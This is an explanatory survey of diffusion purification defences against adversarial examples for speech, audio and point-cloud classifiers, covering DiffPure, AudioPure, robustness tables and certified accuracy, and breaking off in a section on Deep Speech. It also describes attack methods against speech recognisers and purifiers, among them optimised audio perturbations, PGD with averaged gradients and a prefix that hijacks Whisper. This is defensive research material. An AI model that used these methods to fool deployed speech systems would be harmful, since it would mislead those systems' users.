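# Diffusion purification for audio, speech and point-cloud models

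## How diffusion purification works, and how sound and 3D shapes differ from images

Diffusion purification is a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. Every input passes through a purifier before it reaches the model. The purifier adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of generative model best known for producing images. Removing the noise is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Researchers introduced the method for image classifiers in 2022 and soon applied it to sound, 3D shapes and a few other kinds of data.

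A defence for speech recognition has to counter attacks like an early one in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018). Carlini and Wagner added faint noise to recordings of people speaking, computed for each recording so that DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, would transcribe a phrase they chose. They tried ten random target phrases on each of 100 recordings, and every attempt produced a transcript that matched the target letter for letter. The noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking in it.

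The attack is an optimisation problem. Write the recording as a list of numbers x and the added noise as δ. The attacker minimises

|δ|² + c · loss(x + δ, target phrase)

while keeping the loudness of δ under a ceiling. The loss falls as the transcript approaches the target, and the constant c sets how much that counts against keeping δ small. Because the whole recogniser is differentiable, the attacker can calculate how each sample of the recording should move to lower the loss. Once a solution turns up, the attacker lowers the ceiling and searches again, until nothing quieter works. The method has aged well: Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, still use it as a test, now on four recognisers that include OpenAI's Whisper.

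A purifier placed in front of DeepSpeech adds random noise to the doctored recording, and its diffusion model then rebuilds clean speech from the result. If this works, DeepSpeech transcribes what the speaker said. DeepSpeech doesn't need retraining, and the defender doesn't need to know in advance which attack to expect, because the diffusion model is trained only on clean data.

### The forward and reverse processes

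A diffusion model has a forward process, which adds noise, and a reverse process, which takes it away. The forward process involves no learning. It mixes the input with Gaussian noise by a fixed schedule, and a single formula gives the result after t steps:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z

Here x is the original input, z contains one random number from a standard normal distribution for each number in x, and ᾱ_t (read "alpha-bar") starts at 1 and shrinks with every step, so the input fades as the noise grows. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains one of its models with a 200-step schedule in which the noise added at step n has a variance of 0.0001 · n. After three steps, the input keeps 99.97% of its amplitude and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024. After 100 steps, those figures are 78% and 0.63.

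The reverse process relies on a neural network. In training, the network receives clean examples mixed with known noise at every level, and it learns to predict the noise. To go back one step, the sampler uses that prediction:

x_(n−1) = [x_n − β_n / √(1 − ᾱ_n) · predicted noise] / √(1 − β_n) + a little fresh noise

where β_n is the variance that the forward process added at step n. Starting from pure noise and repeating this to the end generates a new image or sound out of nothing. A purifier does something more modest. It runs the forward process only as far as a chosen purification step t*, and then runs the reverse process from t* back to zero. At t* most of the original is still there, so the output resembles the input. And because both halves involve random draws, the same recording comes out slightly different every time, which will matter for the attacker.

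*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, by Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), introduced this procedure for images under the name DiffPure, and later work adapted it to other data. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes two of those adaptations, one to 3D data and one to audio waveforms. DiffPure treats time as continuous, running from 0 to 1, and models both processes with stochastic differential equations, which describe a quantity that drifts and also changes randomly. The small steps above approximate these continuous processes, but not closely enough for sound without some corrections, which Wu and colleagues had to make in their defence, AudioPure.

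On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, DiffPure reached a robust accuracy of 70.64%. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The best comparable network without extra training data reached 65.24% using adversarial training, the main rival approach, in which a model learns from attacked examples. DiffPure's running time grows in proportion to t*, and Nie and colleagues concede that this rules out real-time use.

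### Choosing t*

Too little noise leaves the attacker's change in place, and too much destroys the content. Nie and colleagues offer some theory for both effects. They prove that clean and attacked inputs become statistically harder to tell apart as the forward process runs, in the sense that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, never rises. The theorem does not establish how much difference remains at any particular t*. The same argument holds for any pair of distributions, so recordings of "yes" and recordings of "no" also become harder to tell apart.

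Their second theorem limits how far the purified input x̂ can end up from the clean original x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where δ is the attacker's change, γ is zero at t* = 0 and grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Both terms with γ in them get larger as t* does. The bound is therefore at its smallest with no purification at all, when it is simply the size of the attacker's change. So the formula captures what noise costs, and the case that noise helps has to come from experiments.

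In Nie and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack rose with t* up to a point and then fell. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased accuracy under one attack from 77.43% to 81.40% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.03% to 89.02%. The best t* was always small but depended on the attack, ranging from 0.075 for small changes to pixel values to 0.15 for an attack that warps the picture.

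Wu and colleagues measured the same trade-off on spoken digits, using n* for the purification step. The attack budget in the table is the largest change the attacker may make to any one sample, and the entries are robust accuracies in percent.

| Attack budget | n* = 1 | n* = 2 | n* = 3 | n* = 5 | n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
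| 0.008 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

One step works best against the weakest attacker but is useless against the strongest. At ten steps, the attacker's budget hardly affects the results, which suggests that the purifier's own noise causes most of the errors by then. The attack ran for only ten iterations, so the results probably overstate the defence's robustness. A defender also has to fix t* in advance, without knowing the attacker's budget.

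### Waveforms, spectrograms and point clouds

An image is a grid of fixed size, and most image diffusion models depend on that. Sound comes as either a raw waveform or a spectrogram. A waveform is a long list of air-pressure readings; DeepSpeech takes 16,000 of them per second, each a 16-bit number. Software computes a spectrogram by cutting the waveform into short frames and measuring each frame's energy at each frequency. Many systems use a Mel spectrogram, whose frequency scale follows human hearing.

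A typical recogniser converts the waveform into a spectrogram before classifying it, so a purifier can work on either one. A spectrogram is two-dimensional, with time along one axis and frequency along the other, so it can be treated as an image. However, DiffPure can't be reused unchanged, because its diffusion model accepts only a fixed width and height, and clips vary in length. Wu and colleagues also found that purifying spectrograms worked less well than purifying waveforms, and they suspect this is because a spectrogram carries less information than the waveform it came from.

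A small change is harder to define for sound than for images. The usual budgets limit either the largest change to any one number (the ℓ∞ norm) or the overall size of the change (the ℓ2 norm), and neither measures how audible the change is. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) exploits auditory masking, in which a loud tone hides weaker ones close to it in frequency. Its attack kept a 100% success rate on full-sentence targets with changes that were effectively imperceptible in a study with human listeners. Other attacks leave the speech unchanged and add a sound before it, so a limit on the change per sample doesn't naturally describe them. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes earlier work by Raina and Gales in which one short prefix, the same for every recording, made Whisper translate speech that it was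 supposed to transcribe.

Point clouds differ from images even more than sound does. A point cloud represents an object as a set of positions in space, which may come from a laser scanner, a stereo camera or a design program. *PointDP* (Sun, Nie et al., 2022) uses ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, and takes 1,024 points from the surface of each. With three coordinates per point, that makes 3,072 numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 photograph. But the points have no order, so a classifier has to give the same answer however they are listed. They also have no colour or texture. Because the points carry so little information, PointDP also gives its diffusion model a compressed description of the input shape to guide denoising.

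Attackers can also shift, drop or add points in a point cloud, whereas in an image they can only alter pixel values. Shifting points resembles altering pixel values, and noise plausibly drowns it out in the same way. Adding and dropping points are different because the forward and reverse processes move points without changing how many there are. A purifier may pull a stray point back to the surface, but it cannot restore a missing one. Measures such as the Chamfer distance, which matches each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, can compare clouds of different sizes. Sun and colleagues kept to the ordinary norms because the Chamfer distance violates the triangle inequality and so is not a true distance.

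### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute gradients through it, as Carlini and Wagner did. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or trains the attack on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers to the target. Transfer worked well in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), where adversarial speech built on the small version of Whisper also misled the tiny and large versions. People who transcribed the audio got only 5.47% of the words wrong.

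An attacker designs an adaptive attack against the whole defended system, including the purifier. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. If the attacker knows every parameter of the recogniser but computes gradients only through the recogniser, the attack is white-box but not adaptive, and a robustness figure from such a test can be very misleading.

These tests mainly use projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that raises the error, and, if the result exceeds the attack budget, moves back to the nearest permitted input. The attacker repeats these steps, often a hundred times or more. PGD enforces the budget as a hard limit, whereas attacks in the style of Carlini and Wagner mostly balance the size of the change against the attack's success.

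A purifier hinders PGD because its output is random, so a step that helps under one draw of noise may hurt under the next. Attackers address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), in which they run the defence many times on the same input, average the gradients, and step in the average direction. Nie and colleagues averaged over 20 runs. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, used the same idea to handle the acoustics of a room the attacker has never seen, which, much like a diffusion purifier, randomly distort the input before it reaches the model. He simulated more than 700 rooms and combined the gradients from all of them at every step. Played through a real loudspeaker, his best attack produced the exact target transcript in four of ten playbacks, and in none when he left out the simulated rooms. Ten playbacks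 are very few, though, and listeners could still hear the attack as noise.

The other difficulty is computing a gradient through the purifier. The reverse process runs a large network many times, and ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every run, so memory use grows with the number of steps. An attacker can avoid this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier forwards but computes gradients through a simple substitute, typically a function that returns its input unchanged. This takes little computation but gives only a rough gradient. The adjoint method is more exact. It recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation alongside the first, going backwards from the output, and uses the same amount of memory for any number of steps. Its accuracy depends on small step sizes, which Nie and colleagues checked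 on a simple example with a known answer.

The choice affects measured robustness. On CIFAR-10 with t* = 0.1, DiffPure kept 81.40% robust accuracy against BPDA with EOT, but only 70.64% against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, using gradients from the adjoint method. Testing with only BPDA and EOT would therefore have made the defence look about eleven points more robust. Not all of that gap comes from BPDA's gradient approximation, because the attacks differ in other ways too.

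Gradient obfuscation makes a model look robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist. The usual check is a black-box attack, which needs no gradients. If it beats a white-box attack, which uses them, something is wrong with the gradients. Sun and colleagues used this check to expose the problem in adversarially trained point-cloud models, whose robust accuracy fell to about 10% under black-box attacks. DiffPure passed the check, with 85.42% robust accuracy against a black-box attack on CIFAR-10. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, though, because the black-box attack may be too weak to expose the problem.

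DiffPure's results show how much the attacker's knowledge of the purifier matters. AutoAttack reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%. When Nie and colleagues passed the same attacked images through the purifier, accuracy rose to 89.58%, close to the defended system's accuracy of roughly 89% on clean images. When they aimed AutoAttack at the purifier and classifier together, accuracy was 70.64%.

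The reason is that the first attacker searches for any change that fools the bare classifier, whether or not it would survive added noise, while the second searches only for changes that do survive it. Pizarro and colleagues warn that speech defences that transform the input may likewise stop working once the attacker's optimisation includes them. Even 70.64% is only an upper limit on DiffPure's robustness under that budget, since a better attack could lower it. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports successful attacks on diffusion purifiers using a method designed to handle their vanishing and exploding gradients.

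## Spoken commands: AudioPure

Wu and colleagues presented AudioPure at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. As far as they knew, nobody had used diffusion models to protect an audio system before. They tested it on speech command recognition, in which a system hears one short word and picks it from a fixed list, in this case the digits "zero" to "nine". This is much easier than transcribing a sentence, because every clip lasts one second and has only ten possible answers. The attack is easier too, because any of the nine wrong digits counts as a success, whereas Carlini and Wagner had to make DeepSpeech produce one particular phrase.

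### From waveform to digit

AudioPure takes in a clip as a waveform of 16,000 numbers, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. The forward process first adds Gaussian noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.0245 at the default setting of n* = 3. In the main experiments, the attacker may change each number by at most 0.002, so this standard deviation is about twelve times that limit.

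A diffusion network called DiffWave then removes the noise in three steps, and the system converts the cleaned waveform to a Mel spectrogram. The classifier, a convolutional network called ResNeXt that was designed for images, processes the spectrogram as an image, gives each digit a score and picks the digit with the highest one. Wu and colleagues put a published version of DiffWave in front of an ordinary classifier.

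Kong, Ping and colleagues (2020) designed the *DiffWave* network to generate speech. They trained the digit version on 31,158 recordings by 2,032 speakers, about 8.7 hours of audio. The variance of the added noise rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over its 200 steps. The variances for the first three steps sum to 0.0006, whose square root is the 0.0245 above.

Two observations in the DiffWave paper already pointed towards purification. The first was that the most effective denoising steps come at the very end of the reverse process, and those are the only steps AudioPure runs. The second was that DiffWave could remove other kinds of noise, although it was trained only on Gaussian noise. The researchers mixed test recordings with six kinds of noise, including a running tap, an exercise bike and someone doing the dishes, and fed the results into the reverse process at step 25. They supported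 this second observation with audio samples but no measurements, and noise like a running tap is easier to handle than noise optimised to cause errors.

DiffWave's training data also limits the defence. The reverse process pulls a noisy sound towards the kind of sound in that data, which here is ten spoken English digits. To protect a system that uses other words, the defender needs a diffusion model trained on those words, even if the classifier doesn't change.

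### Two corrections to DiffPure's equations

When Wu and colleagues first used DiffWave in DiffPure's equations, the output still contained a lot of noise and the classifier made more mistakes. They traced the problem to two approximations that work well enough for images.

The first concerns the fresh noise in each reverse step. Its variance can equal β_n, as in the forward process, or the smaller quantity

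β̃_n = β_n · (1 − ᾱ_(n−1)) / (1 − ᾱ_n)

which is the variance that x_(n−1) still has for someone who knows both x_n and the clean signal. DiffPure uses β_n, and earlier work on images had found that the two give similar results. DiffWave uses β̃_n.

With DiffWave's schedule, β_n is larger than β̃_n by a factor of roughly (n + 1)/(n − 1), which is 1.02 at step 100, 1.2 at step 10, 2 at step 3 and 3 at step 2. (At step 1, DiffWave defines the two as equal.) The choice between them therefore matters most at the end of the reverse process, which is the only part AudioPure runs. Going from step 2 to step 1, the larger variance adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.014, versus 0.008 for the smaller, and only one step is left to remove it. Wu and colleagues also got noisy speech when they used β_n to generate speech from scratch with DiffWave. For these reasons, AudioPure uses β̃_n.

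The second approximation concerns the schedule itself. DiffPure replaces the list of β values with a straight line β(t) in continuous time and calculates ᾱ from an integral:

ᾱ(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

An integral approximates a sum well when the sum has many small terms, but poorly when it has only three. For DiffWave's schedule, the integral gives a noise variance of 0.00075 after three steps, when the true value is 0.00060. After one step it gives 0.00015 instead of 0.00010. The error matters because the purifier divides the predicted noise by the square root of this variance, √(1 − ᾱ), to calculate how much to subtract. The error is smaller for image models, which typically have 1,000 steps. DiffPure runs about 100 of them on CIFAR-10, by which point the two calculations differ by less than 1%. Wu and colleagues avoided the error by reading β_n and ᾱ_n directly from DiffWave's list of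 200 values.

With both corrections, the continuous equations do the same thing as DiffWave's ordinary sampler, so AudioPure amounts to adding three steps' worth of noise and running the last three steps of DiffWave. The continuous form is still useful for testing because the adjoint method can compute gradients through it. Wu and colleagues don't report the system's accuracy without the corrections, so their results don't show which correction mattered more.

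### Results on the ten digits

In the white-box tests, Wu and colleagues ran PGD against the whole system, including the purifier, for up to 100 iterations. The perturbation limit was 0.002 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.253 in the ℓ2 norm. They also tried FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that submits many slightly different versions of a clip and estimates the gradient from the resulting scores. The table gives accuracy in percent.

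| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 10 iterations | ℓ∞, 100 iterations | ℓ2, 10 iterations | ℓ2, 100 iterations | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Low-pass filter | 100 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 73 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 89 | 84 | 89 | 84 | 86 |
| AudioPure on spectrograms | 99 | 92 | 71 | 74 | 49 | not reported |

The low-pass filter removes high frequencies from the clip. Wu and colleagues tested four similar transformations, such as smoothing the waveform and lowering its sampling rate, and all four also ended at 1% and 0%. These transformations are fixed and easy to differentiate, so an attacker optimises through them.

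AudioPure's main competitor is adversarial training, which it beats by 13 points under the ℓ∞ attack and by 19 under the ℓ2 attack. The ℓ2 comparison is a little unfair, because the adversarially trained model saw only ℓ∞ attacks in training. But weakness against unfamiliar attacks is the usual complaint about adversarial training, and a purifier that has never seen any attack doesn't have that weakness. Adversarial training did better on clean clips and against FAKEBOB, where it scored 92% to AudioPure's 86%. If a defender worries mainly about attackers without access to the model, these figures give no reason to prefer AudioPure.

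Wu and colleagues don't say how many clips they used for the attacks on digits, so it's unclear how reliable the differences are. They may have attacked 100, since every accuracy is a whole percentage and they used 100 clips to measure running time and to test a second dataset. With 100 clips, sampling error alone means the true accuracy could be from about 76% to 90% where the table gives 84%, and from about 61% to 79% where it gives 71%. AudioPure's lead under the ℓ∞ attack would then be likely but not certain, while its lead under the ℓ2 attack would be clearer.

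Other ways of cleaning the waveform did much worse than AudioPure. Wu and colleagues trained Conv-TasNet, a network originally built to separate overlapping voices, to undo PGD attacks on the digit clips. Accuracy was 98% on clean clips but only 1% after 70 iterations of an attack on the whole system. Further training on such attacks raised the accuracy under attack to 41% but lowered clean accuracy to 90%. AudioPure kept 84% under the same attack. Wu and colleagues also adapted an image defence that searches a generative network for the closest clean example, but its accuracy on clean clips was only 8%.

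Conv-TasNet may have failed partly because it adds no noise of its own, but it differs from DiffWave in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it. Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the noise and training DiffWave on perturbed clips. Accuracy after ten iterations of PGD was 89% with or without this training, and after 70 iterations it was two points lower with it. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) later tested AudioPure's noising and denoising stages separately.

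The two budgets in the table are related in a way that makes the ℓ2 result surprising. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples. If the attacker changes every one of them by the full 0.002, the ℓ2 size of the change is

0.002 · √16,000 = 0.253

which is exactly the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 attacker can therefore make every change that the ℓ∞ attacker can, and many others besides. For example, it can leave most of the clip alone and change 160 samples, a hundredth of a second, by 0.02 each. That is nearly as large as AudioPure's noise, while an ℓ∞ change is always twelve times smaller.

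A perfect ℓ2 attack would do at least as much damage as a perfect ℓ∞ attack, and probably more. Adversarial training and spectrogram purification both score lower under the ℓ2 attack, but AudioPure scores 84% under both attacks. Perhaps the ℓ2 attack's extra freedom doesn't help against AudioPure, or the attack failed to find more damaging changes that were available.

### Purifying the spectrogram instead

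In the spectrogram version, Wu and colleagues purify the audio after the waveform has been converted to a Mel spectrogram. An image diffusion model adds noise to the spectrogram and then removes it. No suitable model existed, so they trained one on spectrograms of the digit clips, with the same 200-step schedule as DiffWave. The model works on a 32-by-32 grid.

The spectrogram version recognised 99% of clean clips, two points more than the waveform version. It was still ahead after ten iterations of the ℓ∞ attack, at 92% to 89%. But its accuracy fell to 84% after 20 iterations, 78% after 30 and 71% after 100, while the waveform version lost only five points between 10 and 100 iterations. Under the ℓ2 attack, the spectrogram version's accuracy fell from 74% to 49%.

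Stopping the test at ten iterations would have ranked the wrong method first under the ℓ∞ budget. Several of AudioPure's other results come from ten-iteration attacks, which affects how far those results can be trusted.

The waveform model was an existing one from a group that specialised in generating speech, whereas the spectrogram model was built for this test. Wu and colleagues attribute the spectrogram model's weaker results to the information a spectrogram discards, but a better spectrogram model or a different amount of noise might also have closed some of the gap. The results support purifying the waveform over the spectrogram with these two models, but they are less convincing as evidence for a general rule.

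### How much noise an attack budget requires

The best value of n* rose with the attacker's budget. Without purification, accuracy was 3% at a budget of 0.002 and 0% at any larger budget. In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues fixed n* at 5 and kept raising the budget. Accuracy was 82% at 0.01, 67% at 0.02, 42% at 0.03, 14% at 0.04 and 0% at 0.05. A listener would notice the distortion by 0.03, so the lowest accuracies come from audible attacks.

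All these results follow a simple pattern when the budget is divided by the standard deviation of the purifier's noise. The table lists every combination with up to five steps where this ratio is above 0.3.

| n* | Noise (standard deviation) | Attack budget | Budget ÷ noise | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.33 | 85 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 76 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.41 | 69 |
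| 2 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.46 | 70 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 67 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.65 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 42 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.92 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.05 | 1.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 1.60 | 0 |

Accuracy falls almost steadily as the ratio of budget to noise rises, whichever n* produced the noise. The defence remains effective while the budget is at most a third of the noise, fails on about half of the clips when the budget reaches two-thirds or three-quarters of the noise, and fails completely once the budget is clearly larger than the noise.

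A defender can't keep adding noise, because by ten steps, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.074, the purifier itself seems to cause most of the errors. With DiffWave and these ten words, the largest attack budget at which AudioPure still gets four in five clips right is roughly 0.01. The real limit is probably lower, because the attacks in the n* comparison ran for only ten iterations.

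The default of three steps looks like a compromise that gives up some accuracy against weak attacks for protection against stronger ones. AudioPure uses the same n* for every clip. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), diffusion defences for audio still typically use one purification schedule for all inputs.

### Other classifiers, other keywords and running time

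AudioPure's protection doesn't depend much on the classifier. Wu and colleagues put it in front of three other image-style networks and measured accuracy between 79% and 85% after 70 iterations of ℓ∞ PGD, compared with 84% for ResNeXt. It did less well with M5, which classifies the raw waveform without computing a spectrogram, raising accuracy under attack from 12% to 70%. M5 was also the least accurate of the five networks on clean clips, at 94%, so the attack doesn't explain all of the shortfall.

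Accuracy under attack fell more when the vocabulary changed. The Qualcomm Keyword Speech Dataset contains 4,270 recordings of four keywords, lasting between 0.48 and 1.92 seconds. Wu and colleagues trained a new classifier that accepts clips of any length, trained DiffWave for another 50,000 steps on the new words, and set n* to 2. The defended system recognised 91% of the 100 test clips when they were clean and 61% after a ten-iteration PGD attack with a budget of 0.002. The undefended system recognised 100% of the clean clips and none of the attacked ones. With the same attack and n*, the defended system had recognised 90% of the spoken digits.

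The result shows that a waveform purifier can handle clips of different lengths, but clean accuracy dropped by nine points, and ten iterations is a light test. The drop may be due to the smaller amount of training data, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this. DiffWave originally learned the digits from more than 31,000 recordings, and only 3,770 were available for the new keywords.

AudioPure is also slow. On an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, the system took 0.10 seconds to process a one-second clip without purification, 0.55 seconds with one purification step, 1.02 with three and 2.68 with ten. Each step after the first adds about a quarter of a second. With the default three steps, the answer comes about a second after the word, a delay that someone using a smart speaker would notice.

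Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed *DualPure* to make purification faster, particularly for the voice controls of self-driving cars. Their defence first disrupts the waveform, then runs a diffusion model on the spectrogram. They describe it as fast enough for real-time use and report improvements of about 6.3% under white-box attack and 1.1% under black-box attack. So purifying the spectrogram may still be useful as a second step, even though it did worse on its own.

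### Certified accuracy

The robust accuracies above are only upper limits, whereas randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that no attack can break. The defender adds Gaussian noise to a clip many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, where p is above one half. Then no change to the clip with an ℓ2 size below

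radius = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 1 when p is 0.84, so confident votes and heavy noise both make the radius larger. Certified accuracy is the share of clips for which the answer is right and the radius is at least the stated size.

Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each clip. To save time, they had DiffWave remove the noise from each copy in one step instead of many. They compared the result with smoothing applied to the ordinary classifier and to a classifier trained on noisy clips. The entries are percentages, and σ is the noise level.

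| System | σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on noisy clips | 0.5 | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
| AudioPure | 0.5 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |
| Ordinary classifier | 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on noisy clips | 1.0 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| AudioPure | 1.0 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

AudioPure matches the specially trained classifier at small radii and beats it at large ones, even though its own classifier was not trained on noise. AudioPure's guarantees are still weak in absolute terms. At a radius of 0.25, it certifies only 40% of clips, while 84% survived the PGD attack at a nearly identical ℓ2 budget of 0.253.

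Most of that gap comes from the noise. Even at radius 0, where there is no attack to resist, AudioPure gets only 45% of clips right, because noise at σ = 0.5 is at least 20 times stronger than the noise at n* = 3 and masks much of the speech. But reducing the noise also reduces the largest radius the defender can certify. With 100,000 copies and the usual 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote shows only that p is above 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.8, the largest certifiable radius is 3.8 times the noise. At n* = 3 that radius is 0.093, little more than a third of the ℓ2 budget. To certify the whole budget, the defender would need the noise of about nine steps and a unanimous vote on every clip.

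The 40% and the 84% also come from different systems. The 40% is for a system that takes a vote over 100,000 heavily noised copies, and the 84% is for AudioPure at n* = 3, which makes a single decision on a lightly noised clip. The certificate doesn't apply to the second system, which therefore has no guarantee at this budget, and its true robustness doesn't necessarily lie between the two figures.

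It is also unclear what σ means in the table. In randomised smoothing it is normally the standard deviation of the noise, but in their appendix Wu and colleagues write the noisy clip as x + √σ · z and choose the diffusion step at which (1 − ᾱ_n)/ᾱ_n equals σ. Both expressions make σ a variance. If σ is a variance, σ = 0.5 gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 and corresponds to about step 89 of DiffWave's schedule. If it is a standard deviation, 0.5 corresponds to about step 66.

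The correct radii for σ = 0.5 depend on which value went into the formula. For example, if the noise was 0.71 and the formula used 0.5, the true radii are about 40% larger than those in the table. The results for σ = 1 are unaffected because 1 is its own square root. At that noise level, AudioPure certifies 22% of clips at radius 0.25.

### How hard the attacks pushed

Wu and colleagues made their white-box attack adaptive. The forward process is easy to differentiate, since it only multiplies the clip by a constant and adds noise. They used the adjoint method to compute gradients through the three reverse steps, and ordinary backpropagation for the spectrogram and the classifier.

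With PGD run for up to 150 iterations, accuracy stopped falling after about 70. Changing the number of random runs in EOT barely affected the result. FAKEBOB, which needs no gradients, did slightly less damage than PGD, so there was no obvious sign of gradient obfuscation. Another black-box test used clips made by attacking a copy of the defended system, trained on that system's outputs. These clips reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 22% but left the defended system at 99%, with n* = 1.

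Based on this evidence, they regard the attack as close to optimal. The checks rule out some problems, such as too few iterations or gradients swamped by random noise, but not gradients that are wrong in a consistent way, because averaging leaves such an error in place and extra iterations repeat it. This doubt about the adjoint method's gradients applies to diffusion purification in general. AudioPure runs its network only three times per clip, though, so ordinary backpropagation through the whole purifier should have been feasible, and comparing the two kinds of gradient would have been a useful check. The equal scores under the two budgets are another reason to suspect that the ℓ2 attack fell short.

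Independent tests of AudioPure on spoken digits are rare. An unsigned, undated web page, *Diffusion-based Defences for Adversarial Audio*, gives results from one, averaged over five runs. The test used the same kinds of attack, apparently on 100 clips.

| Test of AudioPure | Wu and colleagues (%) | Web page (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97 | 95.2 |
| ℓ∞ PGD, 10 iterations | 89 | 80 |
| ℓ∞ PGD, 70 iterations | 84 | 65.2 |
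| ℓ∞ PGD, 100 iterations | 84 | 63 |
| ℓ2 PGD, 10 iterations | 89 | 59.6 |
| ℓ2 PGD, 100 iterations | 84 | 29.2 |
| FAKEBOB, 200 iterations | 86 | 77.6 |

The differences are large and grow with the number of iterations. In the new test, PGD was still becoming more effective between 70 and 100 iterations, whereas Wu and colleagues had found that it levelled off in that range. The ℓ2 attack was far more effective than the ℓ∞ attack, as expected from the geometry of the two budgets.

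This is still weak evidence. The page gives neither the attack budgets nor the method for computing gradients, and a larger budget could explain all of the results. It also presents AudioPure as a rival to a new defence, MultiDiff, whose developers had no particular reason to make AudioPure perform as well as it could. The FAKEBOB result on the undefended classifier counts slightly against a larger budget. With the same number of iterations and samples, the attack left the classifier with 36.6% accuracy, compared with 21% in the original experiments, and a much larger budget should have pushed accuracy lower. But the undefended classifiers may have differed, and the FAKEBOB result for AudioPure rests on only 53 clips.

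In the same tests, 74% of clips were still classified correctly with DualPure after 100 iterations of the ℓ∞ attack, and 41.2% after 100 iterations of the ℓ2 attack. DualPure took 0.07 seconds per clip, compared with 0.50 for AudioPure. The best version of MultiDiff reached 83.2% and 43.8% under the same two attacks. Under the ℓ2 attack, fewer than half of the clips were classified correctly with any defence in the comparison, although AudioPure had originally withstood that attack as well as any other.

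## Transcribing whole sentences

A recogniser that transcribes sentences is harder to protect than one that identifies single digits, because it has many more chances to go wrong. Whisper predicts each piece of a transcript from more than 50,000 possible tokens, and each prediction depends on the pieces before it, so one mistake can lead to others. A purifier has to preserve much more detail as a result. AudioPure got 3% of clean digits wrong. If a purifier caused errors in words at the same rate, and the errors were independent, only about three in four ten-word sentences would be transcribed correctly.

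The usual measure of a transcript is the word error rate, or WER:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words the speaker said, S is how many of them the recogniser replaced with other words, D is how many it left out, and I is how many words it added. The character error rate (CER) counts characters instead of words. If someone says "call my mom" and the recogniser writes "call by mom", the WER is 33% and the CER is 9%. Both rates can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can add any number of words.

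Targeted attacks also make it less clear what counts as a successful defence. The attacker wants the model to output one particular sentence. Any other transcript, even nonsense, defeats the attack, but recovering what the speaker said is much harder.

### AudioPure's purifier in front of Deep Speech

In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) put AudioPure's waveform purifier in front of Deep Speech. They used 900 English sentences from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech recordings, split equally among clips of one to two, three to four, and six to seven seconds.

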